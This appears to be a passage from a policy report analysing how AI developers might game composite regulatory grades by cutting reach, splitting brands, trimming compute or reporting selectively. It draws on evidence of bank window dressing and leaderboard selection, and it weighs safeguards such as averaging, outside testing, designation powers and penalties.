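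## How developers could game a combined grade

Any legal threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it, as the tonnage thresholds in the EU's REACH regulation do for chemical firms. When a grade combines capability and deployment scale, developers can also choose which of the two to cut, and the rule for combining them determines which cut lowers the grade more.

### Which cuts pay under each rule

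Suppose a regulator scores a model's capability *h* and its reach *e* from 1 to 4 each. Lowering capability by one point costs the developer *a* dollars a year in lost sales, and lowering reach by one point costs *b* dollars.

Under a weighted sum, *wh* + *ve*, where *h* is the capability class and *e* is the reach class, cutting capability by one class lowers the total by *w* points, and cutting reach by one class lowers it by *v*. The developer compares the cost per point of cutting capability, *a*/*w*, with that of cutting reach, *b*/*v*, and makes the cheaper cut. Under a product, *he*, cutting capability by one class lowers the total by *e* points, and cutting reach by one class lowers it by *h*. A developer with a very capable model and few users therefore loses more points per class by cutting reach, even if the model's capability is the main worry.

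If the combined grade is the minimum of the two scores, a developer that keeps its reach score at 1 gets the lowest grade no matter how capable its model becomes. A developer can't improve a grade based on the maximum by lowering the smaller score.

In an invented example, a model scores 4 for capability and 2 for reach. One class of capability is worth $90 million a year to the developer, and one class of reach is worth $20 million. High duties cost $50 million a year more than Medium duties, which cost $30 million a year more than Low duties. The sum, minimum and maximum use the same cut-offs as for the four systems compared earlier. A product of 8 or more is High, and a product of 4 to 7 is Medium.

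| Rule | Grade now | Cheapest way to drop a grade | Saving in duties | Cost of the cut | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6, High | Reach from 2 to 1 | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Product | 8, High | Reach from 2 to 1 | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Minimum | 2, Medium | Reach from 2 to 1 | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Maximum | 4, High | Capability from 4 to 3 | $50 million | $90 million | −$40 million |

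Every rule except the maximum gives developers an incentive to cut reach. Doing so would reduce harms such as wrong medical advice, but it might do little to prevent harm from weapons.

The maximum prevents this trade, but it also gives the developer no credit for keeping reach low, since reach could grow from 2 to 4 without adding any duties. Separate triggers avoid both problems, because cutting reach removes only the duties that depend on reach.

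California's law imposes its additional duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue, so for those duties it works like a minimum with two grades. A developer could avoid them by keeping its revenue under $500 million, but few firms would turn away customers to do so. A developer would usually lose less money by keeping its training run just under 10^26 operations, which would also avoid the basic duties.

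### Lower risk or a lower number

Some ways of lowering a grade are what a regulator wants, because they would reduce the expected harm even if nobody were measuring reach. If a developer cuts a chatbot's users from 40 million to 4 million, the harm from wrong medical advice should fall by about nine-tenths. If it restricts a biology model to vetted researchers, fewer people can misuse it.

Other changes lower the measured input and leave the risk almost the same.

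| Change | Measured before | Measured after | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering one chatbot under two brands or through two companies | 60 million users | 30 million each | None, since the same people use the same model |
| Serving users through another firm's app | 60 million users | 1 business customer | None, if the app works in the same way |
| Restricting free access in the month of the count | 50 million users | 40 million users | A small reduction for one month |
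| Launching a new model just after a yearly count | 20 million users by the next count, if launched before it | 0 until the next count | None, but duties start up to a year later |
| Reporting only favourable test results | Capability class 4 | Capability class 3 | None, since the model is the same |
| Trimming a training run | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Very small |

Trimming a training run is especially attractive. A chemical firm that stays below 100 tonnes gives up the profit on the tonnes it doesn't sell, whereas this developer saves about 6% of its computing bill. The developer also loses very little capability, because noticeable improvements usually take several times as much compute. If it had planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, staying below the limit would require a much larger cut and would probably make the model noticeably less capable.

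Most of these changes can also have innocent explanations. A company may launch a second brand to attract schools, or sell through a phone maker to reach customers there. A regulator that tried to judge each case by motive would have the same difficulty ECHA had with late changes of tonnage band.

### Year-end figures at the largest banks

The closest real example of a composite score with bands is in banking. The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole financial system, so an international group of central banks and supervisors, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, created a surcharge for global systemically important banks. These banks must fund themselves with extra capital, which comes from shareholders and can absorb losses.

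Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, explain how the score works. It is a weighted sum of 13 indicators, such as total exposures, payments and cross-border lending:

score = 10,000 × Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ/*X*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the bank's own amount of activity *k*, *X*ₖ is the worldwide total and *w*ₖ is the weight. A score from 130 to 229 requires extra capital equal to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and a score from 230 to 329 requires 1.5%. A bank with €500 billion of such assets would therefore need another €2.5 billion of capital if its score rose from 229 to 230.

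Banks calculated most indicators from their position on the last day of the financial year, so a bank near a limit could reduce the capital it had to hold by shrinking for a few days. Supervisors call this window dressing. Because the score is a sum, the bank could shrink whichever indicator was easiest to reduce. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that banks trade outside exchanges) has a weight of only 6.67%, compared with 20% for total exposures, but it is much easier to reduce than a bank's whole balance sheet.

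Naylor and colleagues used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which accounted for 97% of worldwide activity in these derivatives. They compared each bank's year-end figure with the quarters on either side. Other rules or slow trading around Christmas could also cause a year-end dip, so they split the banks into 15 that were usually within 40 points below a limit and 55 that were not. They compared how much each group's behaviour changed after the extra capital requirement began to phase in during 2016.

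Before 2016, banks just below a limit and other banks both cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a limit cut more, by over 20% in 2019, while the others carried on as before. After allowing for differences in size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge led banks just below a limit to cut by an extra 8 percentage points. They put the effect at about €30 trillion a year in face value, which is half of the total year-end fall and roughly 5% of worldwide activity. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), puts the share of worldwide activity at 3% to 5%.

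Under the Basel formula, that extra cut would lower the group's average score by only about two points. Banks seem to have moved trillions of euros in contracts to lower their scores very slightly, which makes sense only if they expected to finish close to a limit.

The study's design is strong, but the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but not in 2020 or 2021. The paper's formula for window dressing, as printed, also gives 20% for a bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100, which is twice the real fall. This may be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere treats the results as ordinary percentages. If the formula is not a misprint, the €30 trillion figure should be about half as large.

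Naylor and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Bassi and others (2023) that used daily data on repos, which are short-term loans secured on assets such as bonds. In the last four days of the year, banks close to a limit cut only the repos that counted towards their score, while banks further from a limit cut none. This is a fairly clear example of lowering a score without changing much else, but the study covered only six banks.

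The banking industry disputes the evidence. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, found no clear case of systematic window dressing in American data from 2018 to 2023. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial trade associations, told the Basel Committee that its proposals did not rest on robust evidence. These groups have an obvious interest in lower requirements. The Forum's data also start after the surcharge took effect, so they can't show whether banks changed their behaviour at that point.

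Banks that don't shrink at year-end can lose out when others do, because each bank's score is its share of a total. The Basel Committee notes that correcting one bank's data changes every bank's score in the sample. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2022) warns that year-end cuts may distort the banks' ranking as well as understate their importance. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13 banks had lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end cuts, including three that avoided the surcharge altogether. An AI grade could have a similar problem if it compared models with the frontier, as the EU AI Act does. If the leading developer understated its results, less capable models would look closer to the frontier than they are.

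### How bank supervisors responded

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year. According to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*, it favoured daily averages as the default. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reports that the committee also considered applying the requirement widely, partly because the scores are relative. In October 2026, it published final amendments to address window dressing and began consulting on the scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026).

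The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would go further. It notes that banks' scores on the Federal Reserve's own version of the scale tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. Besides averages, it proposes bands of 20 points instead of 100, with the surcharge rising by 0.1 percentage points per band instead of 0.5. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need $500 million of extra capital when it crossed a limit, instead of $2.5 billion. More banks would be near a limit at any time, but each would gain much less by staying below it. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

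Narrower bands would be harder to apply to AI than to banks. A bank can hold slightly more capital, but a developer can't usefully carry out a fifth of a security programme. Capability scores are also too imprecise to support dozens of bands.

The banking evidence probably applies less to user numbers than to some other inputs to the grade. A bank can reduce its derivatives in December and rebuild them in January, but a chatbot company that turned users away every December might lose them to a rival. Developers can change test conditions and product boundaries without annoying customers, so a regulator should expect more manipulation of those inputs than of user numbers.

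### Leaderboards and compute limits

Direct evidence shows that AI developers select favourable results when they can. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only one score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

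Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score raises the result even if no version is better than the others. Each measured score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to be one that the error raised. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of half. They also submitted several versions to the real leaderboard and found that this could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

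*The Leaderboard Illusion*, as quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found that the leaderboard sampled closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The developers of closed models therefore received more data on what the leaderboard's users liked, and could fit their models to those tastes without making the models better in general.

Unlike a legal grade, a leaderboard exposes developers only to embarrassment if someone discovers the selection. Developers also want a high leaderboard score, whereas they would want a low regulatory grade. These incentives would conflict, because a company that advertises its model as the best on the market at hacking will struggle to convince a regulator that the model is mediocre. Comparing advertisements with official filings would be an easy check, though it would not work for models that developers never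 advertise.

The argument that developers will train models just below compute limits is based on their incentives, and it would be hard to test from outside. Economists looking for bunching, an unusual number of models just below the limit, would need exact compute figures for many models near it. But the two standard ways of calculating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model could be just below the EU threshold by one method, at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and above it by the other, at 1.3 × 10^25. Such imprecise estimates would blur any bunching.

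A low training compute total is also weak evidence of gaming on its own. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the EU threshold, too far below it to look like an attempt to stay just under, and developers have commercial reasons to train efficiently anyway. If regulators want to know whether their thresholds distort training, they will have to collect figures from models below the threshold as well as above it. That would add some paperwork for developers who otherwise have no extra duties, but reporting a single number per training run is a small burden.

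### Safeguards and their costs

An average over the whole period is harder to game than a year-end figure. Suppose a bank holds 100 units of derivatives on 246 working days and 80 on the last four. Its year-end figure is 80, but its average is 99.7, so the late cut barely lowers the average. To lower it by 20%, the bank would have to hold fewer derivatives for much of the year. The same method works for user counts. A chatbot with 50 million users in each of eleven months and 40 million in the twelfth averages 49.2 million.

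More frequent reporting costs money. The Federal Reserve proposes daily averages for derivatives, which banks already track closely, but monthly averages for cross-border claims, because staff may have to work out by hand where guarantors and collateral are. Counting users should be easier, since most hosts record their traffic automatically. The bigger problem for AI is that averages lag behind growth, as with ChatGPT's six-month averages. A regulator could use the larger of the average and the latest month's figure, which would catch fast growth and still make a temporary cut pointless. However, one unusually busy month could then trigger a year of duties.

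Averages do nothing about capability tests or training compute, since those are not daily quantities.

If the law adds up users across all companies with the same owner, a developer can't lower its user count by offering one chatbot under two brands. California already counts affiliates' revenue. But people who use both brands would be counted twice, which could push the company over a limit. The company could avoid this by matching accounts across its brands, but that would somewhat reduce its users' privacy.

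The rule also applies only within the developer's corporate group. The company that sells the model may be outside that group, with the developer owning a minority share in it or having only a contract with it. Röttger and colleagues propose reports from every host, which would cover those cases but involve many more firms.

A regulator can appoint outside testers and fix the test setup in advance so that developers don't choose their own tests. It can also require developers to disclose every official test result, including those from versions they never released. This would stop the kind of selection that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes.

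A rule that simply used the highest result would penalize developers for testing more. If random errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true score, compared with about 0.6 for the highest of two. Fixing the number of official attempts avoids this, and developers could still run as many tests as they liked for safety research.

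Outside testing takes time and requires access to valuable unreleased models. Testers may be reluctant to upset the developers who pay them, unless the regulator assigns the work and handles the fees. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence, as the misleading result for DeepSeek-R1 in Hobbhahn and colleagues' demonstration shows.

**A power to designate.** A regulator can also keep the power to give a model a higher grade than its score implies. In the worked case, the developer spends $20 million on cutting reach to save $50 million in duties. If the regulator restores the High grade with probability *p*, the cut pays only when

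50(1 − *p*) > 20,

which means when *p* is below 60%. A power that the regulator rarely uses would therefore not deter this developer. When the gain is small compared with the cost of the cut, a modest risk of designation is enough.

Banking data offer weak evidence that such powers work. National supervisors can move a bank into a higher band with the Basel Committee's approval, and the conditions for moving one down are stricter. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a limit did less window dressing than those just below it. They suggest that the banks above the limit may expect supervisors to move them back up if they drop below it. Another possible reason is that a bank already over the limit needs a larger cut in its score to get under it, and changing derivatives alone moves the score by only a few points.

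Discretion makes duties less predictable for everyone. A developer with a small user base and a 10% chance of designation faces an expected cost of $5 million a year, even though it hasn't manipulated its grade. Investors may also dislike a rule whose result depends on an official's opinion. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help, but would also make the power slower to use and easier to plan around. Letting the regulator use it only when there are specific signs of gaming, such as a developer suddenly splitting a product just below a limit, seems better than leaving it open-ended.

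A developer profits from a false report if it saves more than the expected fine. If inspectors catch one false report in ten and the developer saves $50 million a year, the fine must be above $500 million to deter it. Under a cap of 6% of revenue, like the Digital Services Act's, a developer with $900 million in revenue would pay at most $54 million, so inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of false reports to make lying unprofitable. Auditing the underlying records would deter false reports more than a slightly larger fine would.

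Severe penalties also burden honest firms. User counts and compute estimates involve judgement, so a developer that fears a huge fine for an error may hire more lawyers or deliberately overstate its figures. The law could reserve the largest fines for knowingly reporting false figures, though it is harder to prove that a developer knew.

Penalties for false figures would not have applied to the banks if their year-end figures were accurate. A regulator could ban transactions whose main purpose is to lower a grade, but it would have to prove that purpose. It is usually easier to choose a measure that a few days of unusual behaviour cannot change.
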